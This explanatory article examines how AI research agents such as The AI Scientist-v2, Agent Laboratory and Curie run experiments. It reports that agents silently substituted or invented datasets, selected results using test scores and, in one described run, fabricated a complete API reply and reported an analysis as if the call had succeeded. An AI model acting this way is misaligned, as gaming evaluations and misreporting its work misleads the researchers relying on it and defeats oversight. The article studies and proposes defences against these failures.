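# Bringing experimental rigour to AI research agents

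## What research agents do and what a sound experiment requires

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out its own steps in at least one stage of research, such as running experiments. Most current ones consist of a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to write prose and code, and a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. An AI scientist system is a research agent, or a team of them, that covers the whole path from idea to written paper. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define agents by whether the system selects the next action, so a chatbot that a person prompts at every step does not count.

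Research agents now write papers that look like ordinary scientific work, but their experiments often do not support the papers' claims. An agent may have tested its method on data it had already trained on, compared it with a weak alternative, or described a different procedure from the one it ran. Human researchers do all of this too, which is one reason scientists use controls, repeated trials and peer review. Much current work tries to apply these practices to agents. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, because its experiments are computer programs that an agent can run without a laboratory.

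### From Adam to the automated research intern

Automated experiments are older than language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King's group commissioned in 2005, looked for the genes behind certain enzymes in baker's yeast. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam proposed candidates by combining a logical model of yeast metabolism with searches for similar genes. Adam then tested them by growing yeast strains with its own incubators and robotic arms. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. The record of this work has 9,312 linked units in a tree ten levels deep, running from the whole investigation down to a single repeat of a single test, with more than 300 observations in it. Anyone who doubted a conclusion could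 follow the tree from the hypothesis to the growth measurements. Language-model agents took over the ability to act but not this kind of record, and Ding and colleagues likewise write that the capability transferred without the verification.

*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system, built by the company Sakana AI with university partners, that went from idea to finished paper, although people had to write a starting code template for each topic. Its successor, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) presented in *The AI Scientist-v2*, needs no template. It writes many versions of an experiment, runs them in parallel and develops the most promising. One of its papers scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the team then withdrew it by prior agreement. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main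 conference, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper by the same team. Agents have since become part of daily work at the companies that build them. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set priorities and judge results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. The agents' record is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI figures showing that agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours unaided but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained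 models.

### One study, from question to paper

The workshop paper, *Compositional Regularization*, is a good example because its experiment is small and the developers published the code with their own critical notes.

The system started from the workshop's theme, which was negative and unexpected results in deep learning, and produced about forty ideas in two batches. People picked three of them to pursue. The one behind this paper concerned compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A child who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 can also work out 3×2, whereas neural networks often stumble over such recombinations. The system proposed a *hypothesis*, a statement that an experiment could show to be wrong: adding a certain penalty during training will make a network better at new combinations. In symbols, the network minimises

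L_total = L_main + λ · L_comp, with L_comp = (1/(T−1)) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖²

Here L_main is the error in the network's answers, T is the number of symbols in the expression, h_t is the network's internal state at symbol t, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty discourages large jumps in the internal state from one symbol to the next. All the workshop reviewers asked why that should encourage compositionality, and the paper gives no good explanation. The original plan also included tests on two standard language benchmarks and on machine translation, but the finished study covers only arithmetic.

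Testing what the penalty does requires a *control*, a comparison case that differs only in lacking the thing under test. Adam, for example, grew yeast with and without an added nutrient, a design that *Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI* describes. In the arithmetic study, the control is the same network with λ set to zero. A *baseline* is the result that a new method has to beat, usually that of an existing method. Here the unpenalised network also provides the baseline, about 84% of test answers correct. Baselines are easy to get wrong. If an agent tunes its own method at length but runs the baseline once with default settings, it will find an improvement that the method didn't cause.

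The agent then writes the program. If the program crashes, the system records the error, marks that version as buggy and may try to repair it later. This process does not catch code that runs but does something other than what was intended. When Yamada and colleagues read the program, they found that the penalty acted on the embeddings, the numbers with which the network first represents each symbol. The paper's text leads readers to think that it acted on the hidden states of the LSTM, the part of the network that reads the symbols in order. Readers who trusted the text would therefore draw a conclusion about a method that the experiment did not test. The work lacked experimental fidelity, which requires that the experiment that was run be the one the paper describes and the claim needs.

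The network learns from the *training data*. The experimenter uses separate *validation data* to choose between settings, such as different values of λ, and keeps back the *test data* to measure the final version on new examples. *Data leakage* occurs when information about the test data gets into training or the choice of settings. The system generated 1,000 arithmetic expressions for training and 200 for testing, and according to the paper, none of the test expressions occurred in training. But each expression consisted of two digits and an operator, which allows only 81 combinations per operator. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times with two operators and found that on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

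Even the 57% figure is probably too low. It comes from counting each repeated test expression only once, which leaves about 115, and dividing by 200. Two operators allow 162 different expressions, and 1,000 random draws have less than a 1% chance of missing any given one, so nearly every test expression should also have appeared in the training data. If so, the test scores measured little more than the network's memory of expressions it had already seen.

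A network starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program give somewhat different scores. The *random seed* is the number that determines those starting values, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. The study used three or four runs per setting. The system then devotes a stage to *ablations*, comparisons that remove one component of a method to measure what it contributes. Setting λ to zero is an ablation of the penalty. The system also varied the size of the embeddings and compared networks with and without attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input.

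The penalty brought no improvement. A finding of no detectable effect is a *null result*, and how informative it is depends on *statistical power*, the probability that the experiment would detect an effect of a given size if there were one. Suppose the control's true accuracy is 84%. With 200 test items for each network in a single run, and treating the two scores as independent, the penalty would have to raise accuracy by about nine percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would usually miss a gain of three points. Averaging over several runs would help somewhat, but it would not fix the leakage. If the test contained almost no new combinations, the null result is almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

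*P-hacking*, the opposite danger, is trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to look significant. If an agent tests twenty useless variants, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, warn that agents could amplify the practice by orders of magnitude because they test hypotheses with so little effort. The arithmetic paper reports a failure, so there is little reason to suspect p-hacking there. However, the system's developers did select among manuscripts, running the whole pipeline several times for each idea and submitting the best one. They wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, so the outcome is weak evidence of how often it does.

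In the last stage, the system writes the paper from its stored results, and a second model that can read images compares the figures with their captions. The finished paper still contained errors. For example, the text and a caption both describe the networks with and without attention as performing similarly, although the first scored 100% on the test and the second about 84%. The developers suspected that the paper's overall conclusion had influenced the caption.

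*Reproduction* means rerunning the original code and data to see whether they give the same result. The developers also did this, and accuracy was again 100% with attention and 85% without. *Replication* means carrying out the study again from its description, with new code or data, to see whether the finding holds. The developers took a step in that direction by replacing the digits 1 to 9 with the numbers 10 to 19, and accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to zero without. A result can therefore reproduce almost perfectly and still depend on one very easy set of sums. Neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions the overlap between training and test data, probably because the manuscript reported none.

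### Three explanations of the gap

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* that language models already produce plenty of novel ideas but are weak at turning an idea into a correct experiment and checking the outcome. Part of their evidence comes from benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in only 16.9% of the data-science competitions in MLE-Bench. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, o1 earned 43.4% of the credit for writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% for getting code to run and 0.7% for matching the published results. The gap is large, but the comparison is loose because the coding and execution scores come from different models.

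Their other evidence comes from 28 papers by five AI scientist systems, which they gave to an LLM judge, a language model that grades other systems' work. The judge found experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers, but it also found unclear or flawed methods in 27, writing problems in 26 and doubtful novelty in 25. Because it criticised nearly every paper on each count, these results give little reason to single out execution. Zhu and colleagues also point out that developers may have published only their better papers.

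If this account is right, agents that code and debug better should also do better science. Their coding has improved. According to *AI R&D Automation*, a summary page, Gemini 3 reached 64.4% on MLE-Bench in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95.5% in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the computed results of published papers. Yamada and colleagues (2026) also find that newer models write better papers, as judged by their own automated reviewer. But that reviewer works from the manuscript and would have accepted about half of the 2025 conference papers that human reviewers rejected, so its scores are weak evidence of sound experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a more direct test, and its results count against the account. Frontier agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without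 help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Zhu and colleagues could reply that they count interpreting results as part of implementation. That would reconcile their account with this result, but "implementation" would then cover most of what anyone would call doing science.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that the difficulty lies outside the agent, because ideas are now easy to generate but still slow to test against reality. For example, Co-Scientist, the company's hypothesis-generating system, picked three existing drugs as possible treatments for liver fibrosis. Testing them still required someone to grow live human liver cells, in which two of the three drugs worked and neither of the two chosen by the Stanford researcher Gary Peltz did. Mathematics and computer science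 are partial exceptions because a computer can do the checking, most clearly when a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof. In most other disciplines, according to the essay, the gap between generating ideas and validating them is widening.

On this account, better models make the problem worse, because each improvement adds candidates to the queue for the same laboratories. Relief has to come from more experimental facilities, automated laboratories and reviewers, who may use agents themselves. The account is persuasive for biology and chemistry but fits machine learning less well, since experiments there also run on a computer and so should be easy to validate. A proof checker verifies the claim itself, whereas running a machine-learning program verifies only that the program produces a certain number. The arithmetic study produced its numbers reliably, but people had to read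 the code before anyone questioned whether those numbers were relevant to the hypothesis.

Bisht and colleagues think the problem is more basic and comes from how developers build and train the models. They confine the claim to the natural sciences and accept that autonomous discovery is more tractable in mathematics. They argue that researchers who use AI tend towards problems with convenient numbers to optimise. The models learn from published papers, which leave out failed attempts and practical laboratory know-how. Training on human preferences then pulls the models' answers towards consensus, and most benchmarks reward single correct predictions instead of long investigations that change course.

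To test for a pull towards consensus, they gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning. On the materials papers, answers from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, against 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. Asking ten models for one hypothesis each, instead of one model for ten, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. The models do seem to produce similar ideas, but the experiment does not show why, since shared training texts could produce the same pattern as preference training. It also compared models only with one another, so it does not show whether ten specialists would have proposed more varied hypotheses after reading the same paper.

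Bisht and colleagues predict that larger versions of current models will converge on the same hypotheses more fluently and keep discarding anomalies that should change their conclusions. Some recent evidence supports this. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers reversed the data behind a benchmark's correct answer. Only 61% of runs followed the new evidence, and in 30% the agent kept the old answer and still received credit. To change this, Bisht and colleagues want training on simulators, a lasting record of what an agent believes and why, and mandatory preregistration, in which an agent files its hypothesis in a public repository before running any test.

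They also deny that better scaffolds can close the gap, citing *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the traces, the stored records of what they did, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. These numbers support the argument less firmly than they first appear to. If reasoning ability matters so much, better models should help a good deal, although the study found that its stronger models reasoned in much the same pattern as the weaker ones. The study also compared only two scaffolds, both general-purpose loops for calling tools. Neither forced an agent to run a control or keep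 its test data separate, so the 1.5% doesn't show how much a scaffold built to do so could achieve.

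## Two AI scientist systems tested for four methodological errors

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two AI scientist systems with public code keep their test data separate and report their experiments fairly. One was The AI Scientist-v2, which produced the workshop paper on compositional regularisation. The other was Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University. Agent Laboratory reviews literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. People can give it feedback at any stage or leave it to run alone.

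Luo and colleagues looked for four errors: choosing easy benchmarks (the shared datasets on which researchers compare methods), letting test data leak into training, picking metrics that make results look better, and post-hoc selection, which means choosing the result to report after seeing how each one did on the test set. They found post-hoc selection in both systems and a preference for easy benchmarks in The AI Scientist-v2. They did not find that either system trained on test data or picked metrics to improve how its results looked. However, both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset of it or with data they had made themselves, and some of the resulting papers did not mention this.

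### A puzzle that no model had seen

Language models are trained on much of the web, including many benchmark datasets and the papers about them. An agent may therefore do well on a famous benchmark because the model has memorized the answers rather than because the agent's method works. It may also choose that benchmark over others simply because it is famous. Luo and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a task called Symbolic Pattern Reasoning.

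Each item in the task is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels a row "accept" if it meets all of several conditions and "reject" otherwise. A condition can concern how many times a shape occurs, the colour at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. For example, a rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The agent gets labelled rows and has to develop a method that predicts the labels of new ones.

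Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules, they knew how hard each dataset was and the best score an honest method could reach, which are seldom known for real datasets. But this design also made the test narrow. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) object that the study covers only one synthetic scenario and two systems, and Luo and colleagues themselves advise caution in applying the results to other systems or fields.

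### Choosing benchmarks

To test how the systems chose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of the puzzle. Each was harder than the one before because it had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They replaced the dataset names with random five-letter codes and shuffled the list for every run. They put an invented "state of the art" accuracy next to each code, with higher figures for the easier datasets. The systems had to pick four datasets to evaluate their methods on.

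Agent Laboratory explicitly chose datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs. In 82.4% of these, it took the first four on the list, which would happen about once in 4,845 runs if it chose at random. When the list showed no earlier scores, it did so 79.6% of the time. This is a poor way to choose, but it doesn't inflate the results, because the list was shuffled and the first four datasets were no easier than the rest.

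Luo and colleagues used The AI Scientist-v2 only to generate research plans and did not run the experiments. When the list of datasets included earlier scores, 47.1% of the system's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores, the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The system then had only meaningless codes to distinguish the datasets, so the lower share is not evidence of good judgement. The comparison does show that the system used the scores to find easy datasets when they were available.

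The reason is less clear. The instructions required a justification of how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to encouraging the choice of favourable benchmarks. An easy dataset is also a limited advantage, because it allows high accuracy but leaves a new method little room to beat earlier ones if they already score highly on it. Only 350 of the 1,000 plans written with the scores in view named any benchmarks, although the instructions required it, so the 47.1% applies to only about a third of the plans.

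### Leakage and undisclosed data

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, in some runs throughout the data and in others only in the validation and test sets. When 20% of the test labels are flipped, a method that has learned the true rule scores 80%, because its answer to every flipped item is marked wrong. A score well above this ceiling means that the program has either seen the flipped labels or used other data. The researchers did not tell the systems about the flipped labels and gave them the ceiling as the score to beat. Each system ran 20 times.

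Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% ceiling once, scoring 71.0%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset. In another run it made up a synthetic dataset, citing faster training or prototyping in its logs. It disclosed neither change in its papers. The AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the ceiling five times, scoring 97.5% once and 100% three times. In all five runs it had used a subset or generated new data, which it did not always disclose in its papers. Without that disclosure, readers would see a perfect score on a named benchmark when the system may have solved an easier puzzle that it created itself.

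An agent can reasonably make a small dataset to try out its code, but the paper shouldn't present the result as if it came from the real data. Doing so is a failure of experimental fidelity, like the misdescribed penalty in the arithmetic study.

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data, but Kasirzadeh said in a 2025 talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, that the systems do peek. The published runs support the paper, since Luo and colleagues traced the impossible scores to substituted data, not to training on test labels.

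Still, the ceiling can reveal only gross leakage. An agent that tuned its method by checking the test score 20 times would typically gain less than one percentage point on a test set of 10,000 items. Nobody would notice such a gain in these runs, which mostly scored below the ceiling, several of them near the 50% expected from guessing. The systems also had little opportunity to repeat the leak in the arithmetic study. The AI Scientist-v2 had generated its own data for that study, whereas the data supplied here were already divided into training, validation and test sets.

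### Two metrics that disagree

A metric is a formula that turns a method's answers into a score. When several metrics are reasonable, a researcher can compute them all and report the most flattering. Luo and colleagues wanted two metrics with equal claims to be the right one, so they invented both. *Shape-weighted accuracy* gives more credit for a correct answer on a row with many different shapes:

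SWA = Σ C_s(S_i) · [ŷ_i = y_i] / Σ C_s(S_i)

Here C_s(S_i) is the number of different shapes in row i, from one to four. The bracket equals 1 if the predicted label ŷ_i matches the recorded label y_i, and 0 otherwise. *Colour-weighted accuracy* (CWA) uses the same formula but counts colours instead of shapes.

They then made two versions of the test set on which the metrics disagree. In one, they flipped 30% of the labels on rows with all four colours, which lowers CWA more than SWA. A simple baseline method scored 66.6% on SWA and 61.6% on CWA on this version. In the other, they flipped labels on rows with all four shapes, which lowers SWA more. A system that chose metrics to make its results look good would report only the higher one each time. Each system ran ten times for each combination of test set and order of the metrics in the instructions.

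Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on the order in which the instructions named them. When SWA came first, it reported only SWA in all 20 runs, including the ten in which SWA was the less flattering metric. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only SWA in the other three. SWA was the higher metric in all three. The difference between three of the ten runs where SWA was higher and none of the ten where it was lower is well within chance (p ≈ 0.21 on Fisher's exact test), though it could be a trace of favouritism.

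The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and SWA alone in two. In the other 16 it reported neither, using substitutes such as the training loss or a metric it invented. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it did this to make its results look better, but ten runs per combination are too few to detect a mild preference for flattering metrics. A score on an invented metric can't be compared with the baseline in the instructions, so a paper that relies on one doesn't answer the user's question.

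### Choosing results by their test scores

Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to judge which one to develop further or report. Luo and colleagues call this step the reward function. In Agent Laboratory, the language model scores each attempt from 0 to 1, while in The AI Scientist-v2 it compares all the attempts and picks one. Both systems give it the test results along with the plan, the code and the other scores.

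To check whether the test results affect the choice, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five attempts from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They first let the system's own reward function choose among the five. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and let it choose again. A selector that ignored the test scores would choose the same attempts both times. They repeated each choice ten times, which gave 200 choices before the reversal and 200 after it.

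The swap changed which attempts both systems picked. Agent Laboratory picked the attempt with the best validation score 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% after it, while its picks of the attempt with the worst validation score rose from 1% to 10%. The change was larger for The AI Scientist-v2, whose picks of the best-scoring attempt fell from 82% to 31.5% and whose picks of the worst-scoring attempt rose from 0% to 49%.

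The shift is far too large to be noise, even though the 200 choices come from only 20 projects and so are weaker evidence than 200 independent ones. It shows that test scores influence what the system reports, so the reported test score is no longer a fair measure of how well the method will do on new data. The numbers do not mean that half of the system's papers report its worst method, because the swap created combinations that seldom occur. A careful researcher who saw excellent validation scores next to a terrible test score would also hesitate, suspecting a bug.

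A simple calculation shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70% and tests each on 1,000 items. Luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. If the methods make their errors independently, the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The expected best score is therefore

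70% + 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 72.7%.

A paper that reports only the winner would show a gain of 2.7 points over a 70% baseline, even though none of the methods is better than the baseline. If the agent had chosen the winner on validation data and then run only that method on the test set, the expected score would have been 70%.

The distortion grows slowly with the number of methods tried and shrinks as the test set gets larger. The expected best score is about 73.6% with 100 methods, and 70.9% with 20 methods and 10,000 test items. In practice, methods tend to fail on the same difficult items, which reduces the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess in the original example falls from 2.7 to 1.9 points. Many machine-learning papers claim gains of about that size, and agents can try a hundred variants far more easily than people can.

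The real methods in a search differ in quality, so choosing by test score finds better methods as well as luckier ones. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments on the data-science competitions of MLE-Bench, where choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. A system that uses test scores in this way therefore gains an advantage over an honest competitor.

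Developers can prevent test scores from influencing selection by keeping them away from the selector. AIRA2, a research agent built at Meta, trains on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores each attempt on a hidden 10% to guide the search and uses another hidden 10% to choose the final entry. Neither the agent nor the program that manages the search receives the test scores.

This separation does not seem to reduce performance. After 24 hours, the agent ranked above 71.8% of competition entries on average with the separation and 56.8% without it. Two more days of searching without it brought no improvement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think the agents without it were optimising for noise, such as lucky divisions of the data and bugs that produced perfect scores. However, they removed fixed divisions, hidden labels and outside scoring together, so the comparison does not show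 how much each contributed.

### Auditing traces as well as papers

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could catch the four errors. They gave an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a list of warning signs for each error and asked it whether a project contained that error. The judge received either the paper and task description alone or those plus the code and traces. There were 200 projects for each error, and half of them contained it.

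The judge was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the traces and code. The table shows how often it detected an error that was present and how often it raised a false alarm.

| Error | Paper alone: detected | Paper alone: false alarms | With traces and code: detected | With traces and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
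| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Part of this improvement may come from the experiment's design. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then changed the traces to match. They do not describe changing the papers, and a paper written before the change could hardly have revealed the leak. Planted errors may also be easier to find in code than natural ones. The judge received the traces and code together, so the experiment does not show which helped more.

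Auditing traces is worthwhile regardless of these percentages, because traces can record facts that even a skilled reader could not recover from a paper that omits them. A paper that reports one method with 72.7% accuracy reads the same whether the agent tried one method or twenty, but the trace records all twenty. A paper can also name a benchmark correctly while the code generates different data. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require traces and code with every paper produced by an AI scientist system. Other work has reached similar conclusions. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) uses their results in its account of a "verification gap", and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that the automated reviewer it tested "cannot be trusted in isolation".

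A venue could not reject papers on this judge's flags alone. Half of the projects in the experiment contained the error, but the share among real submissions may be much lower. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers suffered from post-hoc selection, a judge with 67% detection and 27% false alarms would flag 67 of them, along with 243 of the 900 papers without the error. Only about one in five of the 310 flags would be correct, and the judge would miss 33 affected papers.

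Such a judge could still help decide which papers people should check first. Human reviewers who read the 310 flagged papers would examine less than a third of the submissions but two thirds of the affected ones. A judge given only the papers would be of little use even for this. At 32% detection and 25% false alarms, about one flag in eight would be right, which is hardly better than picking papers at random.

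The 10% is only an assumption, and it is surely too low for some systems. If a system's selector always sees the test scores, every paper the system produces is at risk, and someone who reads its source code once will learn more than a judge who reads the papers one by one.

Traces can also mislead if the agent writes them itself. Yang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to send interview texts to another company's model but had no access key. It invented a complete reply, with a plausible message number and usage statistics, and then reported an analysis as if the call had succeeded. An auditor who looked only at the saved file would have found nothing wrong. The scaffold or the execution environment therefore needs to record the trace automatically, where the agent cannot edit it. Even complete traces do not make automated judging reliable. Yang and colleagues tried an LLM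 judge with a checklist for each scenario, but its accuracy stayed below 85%, so they labelled the runs by hand.

### Would newer models do better?

Readers could object that Luo and colleagues tested old technology, because much stronger models have appeared since. The researchers used the systems' default models, except that they replaced The AI Scientist-v2's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini because Anthropic was retiring Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

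Yang and colleagues' results support the objection for some of the errors. They tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in a simple agent loop, and reused two of the symbol puzzles: the choice among 20 coded datasets and the test with a noise ceiling of 70%. They ran each model on three scenarios per type of error, for 21 runs per type. They found one case of unfair benchmark choice and none of peeking at test data or picking flattering metrics. Three scenarios are few, but newer models seem to follow these familiar rules well.

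Undisclosed synthetic data remains a problem. Yang and colleagues also gave the models files that were empty or had large gaps, so the only honest response was to say that the analysis was impossible. In 36 of 63 runs, the agent finished its report with synthetic data, and in 13 of these it did not disclose this. The instructions had forbidden the agents to stop or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed this pressure, undisclosed cases fell from 13 to two, but the agents still used synthetic data in 35 runs. Much of the concealment therefore came from the instructions, which developers can easily change, but the agents' tendency to fill gaps with invented data seems harder to fix.

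The objection is weakest for post-hoc selection, because the cause lies in the scaffold. A newer model in the same scaffold would still receive the test scores when it chooses what to report. It might ignore them, but the *SciIntegrity-Bench* results don't show whether it would, because the simple agent loop has no separate step for choosing among finished experiments. Developers have meanwhile changed their scaffolds. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, presents a system that checks its work against a rubric at each stage, and reports that reliability depends on both the underlying model and how the software coordinates the agents. The swap test would show whether such checks also keep test scores from influencing the choice of what to report. Serious defects are still present in AI-generated papers, and a recent assessment found them in 114 of 135, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie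 Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026).

### How developers and the press responded

In January 2026, Undark magazine's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* described the impossible accuracies and the undisclosed synthetic data, along with Shah's proposal that journals and conferences audit the logs and code. Sakana AI, which developed The AI Scientist, did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In March, *Nature* published the developers' account of the system, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

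Shah later presented the work at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which draws on a report in *Science*, Shah said the errors took "a lot of sleuthing to track down". The article also says the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. That claim goes further than the paper, in which Luo and colleagues describe systems that took convenient shortcuts with data and did not always disclose them.

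Samuel Schmidgall, co-developer of Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and pointed out that such tools already carry warnings that they need human oversight. Jeff Clune, a developer of The AI Scientist, said the team does not advocate publishing the system's outputs as they are.

Oversight works only if the people responsible look beyond the finished paper. According to NDTV, researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step. Someone who reads only the final draft cannot tell how many experiments the agent discarded. Shah's team therefore wants the tools to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported.

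## Curie and its successors: checks built into the agent's workflow

Logs help people find an error after an agent has finished its work. A system can also check each step during the experiment, before later steps build on a mistake. *Curie* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system of this kind from the University of Michigan and Cisco. Two later projects take the idea further. The Agentic Scientist holds each experiment to a written list of criteria, and Faraday is a model that learned from a judge's scores how to replicate research. All three rely on language models to decide whether an experiment is sound.

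### One question through Curie

One question Kon and colleagues gave Curie was whether the best number of reasoning steps differs between language models. Models often solve problems better when the prompt contains worked examples with intermediate steps, but extra steps may help some models more than others.

An agent called the Architect turned this into a controlled experiment. Its plan varied the model (GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini) and the number of steps (one to six, or ten), and kept the dataset, prompting method and accuracy measure the same. This gave 14 conditions, with GPT-4o mini at one step as the control.

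Curie splits such a plan into partitions, each covering some of the conditions, for example GPT-4o mini with two to six steps. Partitions can run in parallel, and the Architect can change its priorities as results come in. A validator, a software component that checks one aspect of the work, first tests whether each partition is relevant to the original question, which should catch plans that have drifted from it.

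A second kind of agent, the Technician, then writes the program. Before the Technician can run the experiment, a setup validator compares the program with the plan and looks for missing variables, mishandled inputs, placeholders and fixed values in place of measurements. Suppose the program accepts the number of steps as a setting but always loads the one-step examples. It would run without an error and give almost the same accuracy for every setting, and the Architect would conclude that the number of steps makes no difference. The misplaced penalty in the compositional-regularisation paper was a similar mismatch between description and code.

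Next, an execution validator runs the program several times in a clean environment. The clean environment exposes programs that depend on files left over from earlier work, and the repeated runs expose results that vary between runs. Neither exposes an error that is the same in every run, such as the data leakage in the arithmetic study. The setup validator might have missed that leakage too, because the program did what its author intended.

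The results go into a shared record, which guards against language models' tendency to forget earlier results or misreport them. A Technician can add results to its own partition but cannot change the rest of the plan. The Architect can add or remove partitions, change the values of variables and order new runs. The software checks every entry before saving it, for instance by confirming that the path to a results file is valid. It also keeps earlier versions of the plan, which show any change the Architect makes to its hypothesis after seeing the results.

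### What the 3.4-fold gain measures

Kon and colleagues tested Curie on 46 questions from four areas of computer science: 16 on reasoning in language models, 15 on searching large collections of vectors, eight on cloud computing and seven on training machine-learning models. They took the correct answers from published papers and from the documented behaviour of widely used software. As baselines, they used the coding agent OpenHands and Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents. They instructed both baselines to act as professional experimenters, and ran all three systems five times on each question.

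| Share of runs with | Curie | OpenHands | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound experimental design | 97.9% | 83.6% | 82.9% |
| Code that ran and gave consistent results | 78.1% | 32.4% | 6.8% |
| Code that followed the plan | 73.4% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| A correct conclusion | 36.1% | 10.5% | 2.3% |

The 3.4-fold gain is the ratio of 36.1% to 10.5%, so Curie still reached a wrong conclusion, or none, in almost two thirds of its runs. Kon and colleagues attribute wrong conclusions largely to errors in earlier steps, but such errors cannot explain all of them. Curie failed the first three measures in 2.1%, 21.9% and 26.6% of runs. These failures add up to 50.6%, so at least 49.4% of runs passed all three. Since only 36.1% of runs reached a correct conclusion, at least 13% passed the first three measures and still did not reach one.

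These results are early, and all three systems ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Curie's largest advantage was in getting code to run at all. That advantage would probably be much smaller today, because agents in 2026 have completed all the engineering for unpublished research projects without help. The comparison provides less evidence about whether the checks would help a current agent interpret its results.

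Kon and colleagues credit particular gains to particular modules, but they compared only the complete system with the baselines. A failed check also sends the code back for repair, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts. Separating these effects would take ablations of Curie. *The Little Scientist* (2026) runs ablations on another scaffold. One version makes no predictions before each test, another keeps no memory of causal explanations, and a third has none of the scaffold's reasoning steps and only tries ideas and looks at the score.

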